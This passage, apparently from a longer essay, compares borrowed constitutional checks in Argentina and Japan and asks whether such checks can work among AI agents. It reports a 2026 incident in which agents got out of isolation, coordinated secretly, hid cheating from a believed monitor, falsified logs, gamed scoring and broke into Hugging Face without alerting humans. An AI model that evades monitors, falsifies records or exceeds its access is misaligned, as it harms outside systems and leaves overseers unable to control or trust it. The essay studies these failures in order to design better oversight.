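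The study also covers civil and commercial codes, which are easier to transfer between countries than constitutions are. It classes both Argentina and Japan as receptive, but their constitutions had very different histories.

### How Argentina lost its Supreme Court

Argentina's constitution of 1853 closely followed the American model, with a president, a two-chamber congress and a Supreme Court whose justices served for life. According to the American Federal Judicial Center, the court cited the US case *Marbury v. Madison* in 1888 when it declared a law unconstitutional.

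The arrangement seemed to work for decades, at least for people with property. Alston and Gallo (2009), in *Electoral Fraud, the Rise of Peron and Demise of Checks and Balances*, describe Conservative governments that kept power through intimidation and fraud until a 1912 law introduced the secret ballot. The rival Radical Party then won the presidency, while the Conservatives held the Senate. The court ruled both for and against the government, and in 1922 struck down an emergency rent law that the president and congress had wanted.

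Argentina's army overthrew the president in 1930. The Supreme Court approved the coup, perhaps to save itself, and stayed silent while the Conservatives rigged elections for most of the next decade. Juan Perón won the presidency in 1946, and his supporters in congress began impeachment proceedings that forced out four of the five justices by 1947. The justices' failure to check the Conservatives had given Perón a good argument for removing them, and the charges included the court's conduct in the 1930s.

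Alston and Gallo believe that Perón would never have won without the earlier fraud. That is plausible, but nobody can rerun the election. The effect on the court is easier to see. Gallo and Alston (2008), in *Argentina's Abandonment of the Rule of Law and Its Aftermath*, counted the reasons why justices left:

| Reason for leaving | 1863–1945 | 1946–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Death or retirement | 32 | 5 |
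| Voluntary resignation | 6 | 18 |
| Forced resignation | 0 | 20 |
| Impeachment | 0 | 4 |
| Removal by a military government | 0 | 17 |

(They give a total of 65 for the second period, one more than the categories add up to.) Before Perón, nobody had forced out a justice in more than 80 years. Afterwards, almost two thirds of departures were forced, and the average justice served about six years instead of nearly ten. Later governments of all kinds did the same, though some added seats to the court instead of removing justices.

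Impeachment was itself a check that the constitution gave to congress. Argentina allowed it for "bad performance", a looser standard than the American "high crimes and misdemeanors". The legal scholar María Angélica Gelli notes that Argentine politicians have sometimes used impeachment to keep power by controlling the judges. In practice, the justices' formally secure tenure lasted only as long as congress chose not to remove them.

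### Restraint and the acceptance of rivals

American politicians have had similar opportunities. In 1804 Thomas Jefferson's party impeached Justice Samuel Chase, who had attacked it from the bench. The party held 25 of the 34 seats in the Senate and needed 23 votes to convict him, but no charge received more than 19 votes. Congress has not impeached a Supreme Court justice since.

In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to the Supreme Court, which had struck down several of his laws. Congress can change the court's size with an ordinary law, and Roosevelt's party held more than three quarters of the Senate. But the Senate shelved the bill, partly out of respect for the court and partly because the justices had begun to uphold his laws during the debate, which made the bill less urgent.

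In *How Democracies Die* (2018), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue that constitutional checks depend on two unwritten norms. Mutual toleration means that parties accept their rivals as legitimate, even if they think the rivals' policies are terrible. Forbearance means that politicians don't use their legal powers to the full when that would wreck the system. The two norms support each other, because a party that sees its rivals as a mortal threat has little reason to hold back. Levitsky and Ziblatt point out that Perón in Argentina and Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines both took office under constitutions modelled on the American one.

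Madison had already warned against relying on written limits, and his remedy was rivalry between offices. Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that rivalry also has to stay within bounds, because a party that uses every power it holds can disable the offices meant to resist it.

These norms are hard to measure independently of their results, because it is easy to infer from a democracy's survival that its politicians showed restraint. Restraint can also have an ugly basis. Levitsky and Ziblatt acknowledge that American parties found it easier to tolerate each other after the 1870s because both accepted the exclusion of Black voters in the South. Argentina's elites similarly got on best when fraud kept most of their opponents out of office.

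### Japan's unamended constitution

In February 1946, staff of the American occupation under General Douglas MacArthur drafted a new constitution for Japan in about a week. Japanese officials and the elected parliament then revised it, adding a second chamber and a right to a minimum standard of living. It took effect in May 1947, and nobody has amended it since. An amendment requires the support of two thirds of the members of each chamber and a majority in a referendum.

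Japan had some experience to build on. It had an elected lower house from 1890, and party leaders headed most governments in the 1920s. The new system also resembled the British one more than the American, because the prime minister needs parliament's support. The clearest feature taken from the American system was the Supreme Court's power to strike down laws.

Japan's Supreme Court has struck down only about a dozen laws in almost 80 years. Voters can dismiss justices in a periodic review, but they have never done so. One party's dominance, rather than mutual restraint, may explain this record. The Liberal Democratic Party has governed for all but a few years since 1955, and its cabinets have appointed nearly all the justices. J. Mark Ramseyer and Eric Rasmusen found that lower-court judges who ruled against the government on sensitive questions tended to receive worse postings. A government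 has no reason to remove judges who rarely obstruct it, so the lack of conflict is weak evidence that the court is an effective check.

Japan's practice has also diverged from its constitution's text. Article 9 says that Japan will never maintain "war potential", but the country has had well-equipped Self-Defense Forces since 1954. Its governments argue that a force for self-defence is not war potential. That reading allowed Japan to rearm without an amendment, and it is probably one reason the text has survived unchanged.

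The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a general account of such gaps in "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt a formal structure because outsiders expect it, not because it helps with the work. When the structure gets in the way, the organisation keeps it for show and carries on as before. Schools, for example, are strict about who counts as a qualified teacher but seldom inspect what happens in the classroom.

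Meyer and Rowan's article was mostly theory. James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001) later found that many American companies announced plans to buy back their shares but didn't do so, more often where the chief executive had more power over the board. Berkowitz and colleagues give an earlier example from China, where many firms in the early twentieth century called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses.

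### What two countries cannot show

Several differences could explain why Japan's constitution lasted and Argentina's court fell, and two cases are not enough to separate them. Argentina's parliament could not simply vote out the president, while Japan's can vote out the prime minister. Argentina's army was free to seize power, while the occupation had dissolved Japan's. Argentina faced the Great Depression, while Japan had decades of rapid growth and an American promise to defend it.

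Argentina did worse than Japan, even though Argentina chose its model freely and Japan accepted its constitution under military occupation. So choosing a model freely isn't enough to make it work.

Whether a copied constitution counts as a success also depends on when one looks. Argentina's was 77 years old at the time of the 1930 coup, and Japan's turned 79 in 2026. A scholar writing in 1929 could easily have listed Argentina as a success. Both constitutions lasted much longer than is typical. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton (2009) found that half of all national constitutions since 1789 lasted no more than about 19 years. Comparing one famous failure with one famous success does not show how often each occurs.

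### Whether borrowed rules can create their own support

Miller (2025), in *Explaining Constitutional Copying as an Ideology*, uses Argentina as evidence against the argument that a new constitution has little chance of working because checks need habits of restraint that take generations to form.

Domingo Sarmiento, president of Argentina from 1868 to 1874, had built much of his career on promoting American institutions. By then most of the country's politicians treated American practice as binding. In 1870 the newspaper La Prensa complained of a "yankee mania" and described a delegate who cited the United States at least ten times when discussing who should receive a letter of resignation. When the Supreme Court ruled against Sarmiento during his campaigns against rebels, he had to accept the decision because he had come to power on the American model, under which presidents obeyed the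 court, and so his opponents could expect some protection.

According to Miller, commitment to the constitution came more from admiration for its model than from its text. Argentina's clause on emergency powers came from Chile rather than the United States, so politicians ignored it and argued about what Abraham Lincoln had done. The case is hard to reconcile with the view that good drafting is enough.

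Written rules can help more directly by showing people when to object. The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) described rulers who survive by mistreating one group at a time. Each group would lose by resisting alone, and the groups may disagree about what counts as abuse. If a ruler breaks a clear rule, such as a fixed date for elections, every group can see it and expect the others to resist too. The rule's force comes from this expectation, which grows stronger with each successful defence. Chase's acquittal may have worked this way for American judges.

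Habits can grow around a borrowed rule, sometimes within a few years, but in Argentina they also faded. Politicians there appealed to the American model much less by the late 1890s, and in 1930 the Supreme Court endorsed a coup.

### From constitutions to software

In all these cases, the rules applied to people, both in the country that wrote them and in the country that copied them. A designer who applies the rules to programs changes who or what must follow them, as well as the surroundings. The estimates for countries therefore don't apply to software, and a three-point fall in legality can't be used to predict what will happen to a village's electricity. The estimates also don't show that software must do worse. Some of what went wrong in Argentina, such as a military coup, has no obvious equivalent among programs on smart meters.

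The history is more useful for showing what a designer might overlook. If the village copied Argentina's rule, two thirds of the household agents could remove the complaints reviewer for bad performance. A company that supplied 64 of the 96 agents could then, without breaking any rule, remove a reviewer that had ruled against it. American senators declined to use a similar power against Chase, but the company's agents will hold back only if someone has given them a reason to.

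The village could define bad performance narrowly, or require a second body under a different owner to agree to any removal. If no one could remove reviewers, bad reviewers would be protected too.

A low number of reversals would be as hard to interpret in the village as it is in Japan. If the reviewer upholds every cut-off for three years, the operator may be behaving well because it expects a review, or the reviewer may be deferring to the operator. Unlike Japan, the village can plant wrongful cut-offs in a simulated copy of the system and see whether the reviewer reverses them and, if it does, whether the company's agents vote to remove the reviewer.

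## The argument that human checks cannot be transferred to machines

The senators who acquitted Justice Chase had reputations to protect, and Jefferson could not replace them with more obedient copies. A software agent may have no reputation worth protecting, and its owner can copy it at will. Differences like these lead to an argument that transferring checks and balances to machines must fail:

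1. Social mechanisms such as punishment and voting are safe among people partly because other mechanisms limit them.
2. Those limits depend on traits of people, namely a lasting identity, something to lose, partly independent judgment, the ability to refuse, and slowness.
3. Artificial agents lack these traits or have them only in part.
4. Nothing engineers can build does the same work.

If all four premises are true, the checks can't be transferred. The fourth premise is almost certainly true if "the same work" means everything the human trait does, but then it is of little use to a designer. If a substitute only has to keep a mechanism from doing serious harm, the premise is a prediction about engineering and could be wrong.

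### Whether social mechanisms need limits

Some experiments support the first premise. Cooperation collapsed when Nikiforakis let players retaliate freely, and simulated institutions that expelled anyone for a first offence lost honest members.

Boer and Sileno's *Institutional Metaphors for Designing Large-Scale Distributed AI* (2018) offers a more general reason. It compares a government to a single agent whose parts have different powers. The executive has directive power, which turns a goal into action. The legislature has regulatory power, which turns a goal into a norm for everyone. The courts have interpretative power, which settles what happened and how the norms apply. If one body both directs and interprets, it can interpret the facts to permit whatever serves its existing goal. Boer and Sileno call this a short circuit. The village operator would create one if it both aimed to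 cut off a house and decided whether the meter reading justified doing so.

However, the premise doesn't apply to every mechanism. Limits matter for mechanisms such as fines, expulsions and majority votes, which impose something on a party that hasn't agreed to it. Nobody needs a right of appeal when two households swap slots that neither wants to keep.

### The traits behind the limits

Each of the five traits supports a familiar limit:

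| Trait | A limit that relies on it |
|---|---|
| Lasting identity | A ban or a bad reputation follows the offender |
| Something to lose | An official who takes bribes risks a job and a pension |
| Partly independent judgment | A second reader notices what the first one missed |
| Ability to refuse | A clerk declines to carry out an unlawful order |
| Slowness | Others can object before a decision takes effect |

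The best objection to the second premise is that the law already limits companies, which lack several of these traits. Nobody can imprison a company, and its owners can close it to escape its debts and open a nearly identical one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares these "phoenix companies" to agents that clone themselves and obtain new credentials after a sanction. Many countries have responded to phoenix companies with public registers and bans on dishonest directors.

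But those measures work because directors are people who can be identified and who want to keep their savings and stay out of prison. The example of companies shows that a limit can depend on human traits indirectly, but it doesn't show that a limit can work without them.

### What agents lack

Much of the support for the third premise comes from Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026). Törnberg observes that human institutions often rely on persistent identities, reputations and reciprocity, whereas agents can be "copied, replaced or reconfigured". A copied agent has no single identity to ban. An owner loses little by replacing a sanctioned agent, and can reconfigure an agent to remove whatever made it refuse.

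According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), agents can also currently create other agents without registering them or recording the legal authority under which each one acts.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) treats the loss of identity as an economic problem. An agent with a good reputation can preserve it and earn more later, or exploit it now for a single large gain. Suppose a good reputation brings an agent's owner £20 a week and a fraud would bring £150. If the agent is permanently excluded and the owner can't replace it, the owner loses £1,040 in the first year. If the owner can open a new account for £10 and rebuild the reputation in five weeks, the fraud costs £110 and leaves a profit of £40.

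The claim that agents have nothing to lose is less secure. *The Agent Economy* (2026) holds that nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine an agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal device called the "A-corp" for identifying AIs and holding them liable. It answers a similar objection by arguing that an agent doesn't need to feel fear or pain, as long as its behaviour tends towards a goal. A fine can therefore influence a program if money helps it reach its goal and it takes the fine into account. Collusion in the Cournot market fell once automatic fines were in force, which gives this argument some support.

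### The incident of July 2026

An incident at OpenAI provides evidence about independent judgment and refusal. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which was written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. By 13 July these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

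Mistakes in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks. They believed that a program would read the record of their work to check that they had followed the instructions, so they looked for ways to deceive it. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never switched on this check. The intrusion seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The agents cheated even though they believed their work would be reviewed, and that belief led them to put more effort into hiding the cheating.

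A fairly elaborate social order developed within days. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. While active, the successor gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. Shared files had owners. Agents posted HOLD to make others wait, and VETO or STOP to block a step.

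The agents also used precedent. When the owner of one file went silent, a teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and took over when no one vetoed it. The owner later returned and thanked it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could verify who had sent them. At least 19 agents posted keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July.

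The group also expected sacrifices. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and asked them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One agent with a large budget left was reluctant, but others urged it to go ahead. It concluded that its prospects were probably "already near zero" and agreed. Many of these volunteers believed they had already seen forbidden information and would fail whatever they did, so the threat of failing no longer restrained them. Montesquieu noticed the same problem in Russian law, which punished robbery as severely as murder and so gave robbers no reason to spare their victims.

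This order had roles, norms and a kind of property, but few limits on its purpose. Vetoes mostly settled how to pursue the shared project, and no agent was responsible for asking whether the project was allowed. Wijk and colleagues describe no separate body that a reluctant volunteer could appeal to. Some chances to object were little more than a formality. For example, one agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it.

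No one outside the group intervened in time either. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. When the intrusion began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them took part, though some perhaps only briefly.

The incident can't show how agents in general behave, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on one experimental model and the rest on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could partly explain why they helped one another so readily.

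The investigation also had limits that matter for any check. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The three investigators had six days on site and had to delegate much of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They found that these agents often adopted the perspective of the agent whose record they were reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the agents under investigation look more coordinated than they were. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the American board that investigates transport accidents.

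### Agents that objected or refused

A few agents did hold back. One decided that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed out of the intrusion entirely. A second found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, on ethical grounds, but it kept using access it had no right to.

The clearest objection came when an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security, and the first agent dropped the idea. The vetoing agent recognised that the email would be wrong, even though it had probably already joined the intrusion itself.

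The agents could refuse but seldom did, and they were even less likely to seek help from people. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others treated the message board as a sufficient authority. One that noticed a serious security breach reasoned, "We can notify? No user."

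People often fail to refuse too. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, 26 of 40 participants obeyed instructions to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, up to the highest level. When two actors posing as participants refused to continue, only four of 40 obeyed to the end. This suggests that people refuse partly because they see somebody else refuse. Wijk and colleagues don't report that the agent that stayed out explained its decision to the others, and an agent arriving on the board would have seen hundreds of others taking part. The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that agents can't refuse, but better supported if it means that nobody can yet rely on them to do so.

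### Liable operators and reliable records

The fourth premise concerns what engineers and lawmakers could put in place of the missing traits. Törnberg's own answer is to hold identifiable people or organisations accountable for the agents they operate. An operator supplies a lasting identity and something to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests making agents have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do. In the earlier example, where a fraud earns £150 and a lost reputation costs £110, suppose the chance of detection is 80%. The fraud stops being profitable if the agent also risks a deposit $D$ such that

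$$0.8\,(110 + D) > 150$$

which requires a deposit of more than £77.50.

A deposit doesn't help operators control their agents, though. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a person cannot supervise even one agent working at machine speed, and that the person responsible for it must also supervise every agent it creates. In July, OpenAI was easy to identify and had a great deal to lose, but its agents still acted without its knowledge.

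Tamper-evident records replace a community's memory of what its members have done, which is part of what makes a lasting identity useful. A simple version stores a short code with every entry. If $e_i$ is the new entry and $h_{i-1}$ is the previous code, the new code is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

where $H$ is a function that makes it practically impossible to find a different input with the same code. Changing entry 50 therefore changes code 50 and every code after it, and anyone who kept a copy of a later code can detect the change.

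A chain of codes protects an entry only after the system has stored it, so it also preserves entries that were false from the start. In July, agents learned to make the record show a different command or result from the real one. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small and obvious tests. To prevent false entries, the recording program has to run where the agents can't reach it.

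Someone must also be able to understand the records and demand an explanation. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) argues that accountability is a process of giving and demanding accounts, whose aims include learning and better future behaviour. It also argues that agents should be able to take part in this process. Outside readers need more than a log to do this well. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. Wijk and colleagues could interview researchers but had no access to the main model.

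### Delays and independent judgment

Forced delays can replace the slowness of human institutions. A pause between the vote and the transfer might have saved Beanstalk's deposits, but a delay is useful only if somebody uses the time. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, to read the 70,000 messages and files from July. A designer therefore has to reserve delays for a few important actions, such as changes to the rules.

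Restricting information can make agents' judgments more independent. Waites kept source documents from his Critic, and Törnberg recommends recording reviewers' assessments before they see one another's. Boer and Sileno propose a principle of "least information", under which requesters get information only if their social role gives them an adequate reason to know it. A village reviewer could then see the meter readings for a disputed cut-off but not everyone's daily habits.

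Restrictions fail when agents find another channel, as happened in July. Restrictions can also weaken a check by hiding information the checker needs.

Using different model families is meant to reduce the mistakes that agents share, but the studies of correlated errors found that many shared mistakes remain. Using a different model for the reviewer also doesn't give it a motive to act on the mistakes it finds.

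### Human courts and the problem of refusal

A human court can judge independently and refuse to approve what the agents want. It is also slow, which protects people from hasty decisions but can leave harm uncorrected for months. Boer and Sileno point out that courts mostly act when someone who believes they have been wronged brings a case, so the participants have to notice the wrong themselves. In July, no agent tried to tell a human what was happening, so a court would have had no complaint to hear.

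Hugging Face eventually cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. Unlike the agents' own vetoes, this check came from a party that had the means and motive to stop them and that they could not dismiss. But by then many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running for reasons the investigators couldn't determine.

None of these substitutes makes an agent more willing to refuse. The fourth premise has the most support here, but the agents' failure to refuse in July doesn't show that engineers can't do better. Some agents considered reporting but saw no way to do it. A designer could provide a reporting channel and train agents to use it, though someone would have to investigate false reports. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents, which leaves open what those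 controls could achieve alongside other measures.

The fourth premise also looks weaker when the substitutes are judged together. A delay gives a reviewer time, a reliable record gives them something to examine, and an operator's liability gives somebody a reason to pay for the review. If the reviewer can also cancel the action and the operator can't dismiss the reviewer, the combination meets all four conditions of a check. It would still miss actions that nobody thought to delay, and the reviewer could make the same mistakes as the agents.

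### The case for formal rules

Some writers think that designers don't need to reproduce the human traits. *The Agent Economy* proposes replacing social trust with cryptographic identities and smart contracts. Agents would sign their messages, and smart contracts would enforce their agreements. This may be enough for a simple exchange. If a program pays for electricity only once it has been delivered, the buyer doesn't need to trust the seller. The program also can't take a bribe or favour a friend.

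Cryptographic identity does not solve the Sybil problem, in which one party poses as many. A signature proves that a message came from the holder of a certain key, but one owner can hold a thousand keys.

Boer and Sileno's main objection concerns cases that the designers didn't foresee. A smart contract merges a rule with the machinery that carries it out, so an interpreter has no chance to decide that the rule shouldn't apply. The DAO had this weakness. They also reject the idea that a norm works well whenever compliance is high. People follow a good norm where it is useful and break it where something more important is at stake, such as when a resident's boiler fails in January.

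They find a related confusion in how computer security uses the word "permission". A user without permission to open a file usually can't open it, so the word refers to an ability. In most of social life, people need permission for things they are able to do but that are forbidden. Computer permissions also cover single actions, while harm can come from a series of actions that are each allowed. In July, agents used permissions meant for installing software to send messages.

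This argument still allows for formal rules, but it suggests using them where the right outcome is clear in advance and letting someone interpret or suspend them in other cases.

### Engineering without social vocabulary

Another response is that engineers already know how to coordinate unreliable components and don't need words such as "court" or "veto". *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of language models to networks of computers that work on shared data. In both, members can act on outdated information, produce conflicting results or overwrite one another's work.

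This vocabulary describes much of what happened on the message board. An agent that posted HOLD did roughly what programmers call locking a file, which lets only one process change it. The teammate that took over after a countdown did what a backup server does when the main server stops responding. McDermott's advice about misleading names also applies, because calling these conventions "property" and "precedent" can make them seem more like human institutions than they were.

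Fault-tolerant engineering also offers precise guarantees. Under a standard result from the early 1980s, a group whose members exchange unsigned messages can reach agreement despite $f$ members that behave in any way, if it has at least $3f + 1$ members. A group of 533 could therefore tolerate 177 faulty ones. In July, at least about 480 of the 533 took part in the intrusion.

Even with fewer participants, the result would not have settled whether the group should go ahead, because it assumes that someone has already defined correct behaviour. If the protocol had defined it as following the group's plan, the agent that stayed out would have counted as faulty. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete. Language models communicate in ambiguous natural language and can make errors of meaning, while classical models usually assume clearly defined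 failures.

Boer and Sileno give a reason to keep the institutional metaphors. They distinguish systems whose parts exist only to serve the whole, such as the modules of one program, from systems whose parts exist independently and have their own purposes. Ordinary engineering suits the first kind. Agents with different owners are more like members of a society, and somebody has to decide whose purposes prevail when they conflict.

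Boer and Sileno are also more doubtful than many designers about how far the metaphors apply. They argue that an agent could learn social roles from scratch only by taking part in society much as humans do, which they considered impossible when they wrote in 2018. Language models have since learned a great deal about human roles from text. The agent that vetoed the email evidently knew something about how to treat a stranger, but it probably also took part in the intrusion, which suggests that an agent can know a role without performing it reliably. Boer and Sileno recommend starting with requirements that communities have already built into their institutions, instead of expecting machines to discover them.

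### Testing human principles on agents

Törnberg avoids the choice between assuming that human institutions will work for agents and assuming that they can't. He treats principles from human institutions as hypotheses, and proposes seven:

- Members that benefit from a shared good should contribute to it.
- Those with authority should be accountable, and others should be able to contest their decisions.
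- Different bodies should handle functions that need different standards or create conflicting incentives.
- The institution should preserve varied and independent judgments.
- It should reward criticism and correct its mistakes.
- People should set the goals and acceptable risks, while agents choose how to pursue the goals.
- Designers should monitor how the rules work and revise them.

His main example is science done by agents. He designed and runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal to which research agents submit papers through a programming interface. It implements five of the principles. For example, it separates whether a finding is sound from how much attention it deserves, and it allows corrections after publication. Its rules are in a public file that programs can read, and it holds a persistent operator responsible for each agent's work.

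Törnberg would test such rules by giving populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources and changing only the institution. Researchers can't do this with countries, which differ in many ways besides their institutions.

The method can also test how checks interact. Suppose researchers plant 100 wrongful cut-offs in each of four copies of the simulated village:

| Reviewers | Wrongful cut-offs that get through |
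|---|---|
| Same model, shared information | 10 |
| Different models, shared information | 7 |
| Same model, separate information | 8 |
| Different models, separate information | 2 |

In this invented example, different models alone prevent three mistakes and separate information alone prevents two, but together they prevent eight. Someone who tested each measure separately would have underestimated both.

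Törnberg reports no results from such experiments yet, and he declares an interest in MoltJournal's success. A rule that works for agents reviewing papers may fail for agents sharing electricity, and a result for today's models may not hold for later ones. Small tests could also miss behaviour that appears only when hundreds of agents interact for days. He acknowledges that an experiment can test whether agents keep to a goal but not whether the goal is legitimate.

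Still, the method could answer the question about refusal that July left open. Researchers could run two identical groups of agents in which a coordinator asks for something the agents' instructions forbid, and give only one group a way to contact a person. If agents with the channel reported the request and those without it complied, the missing channel would explain much of the failure to report. If both groups complied, the problem would lie more in how developers train agents.
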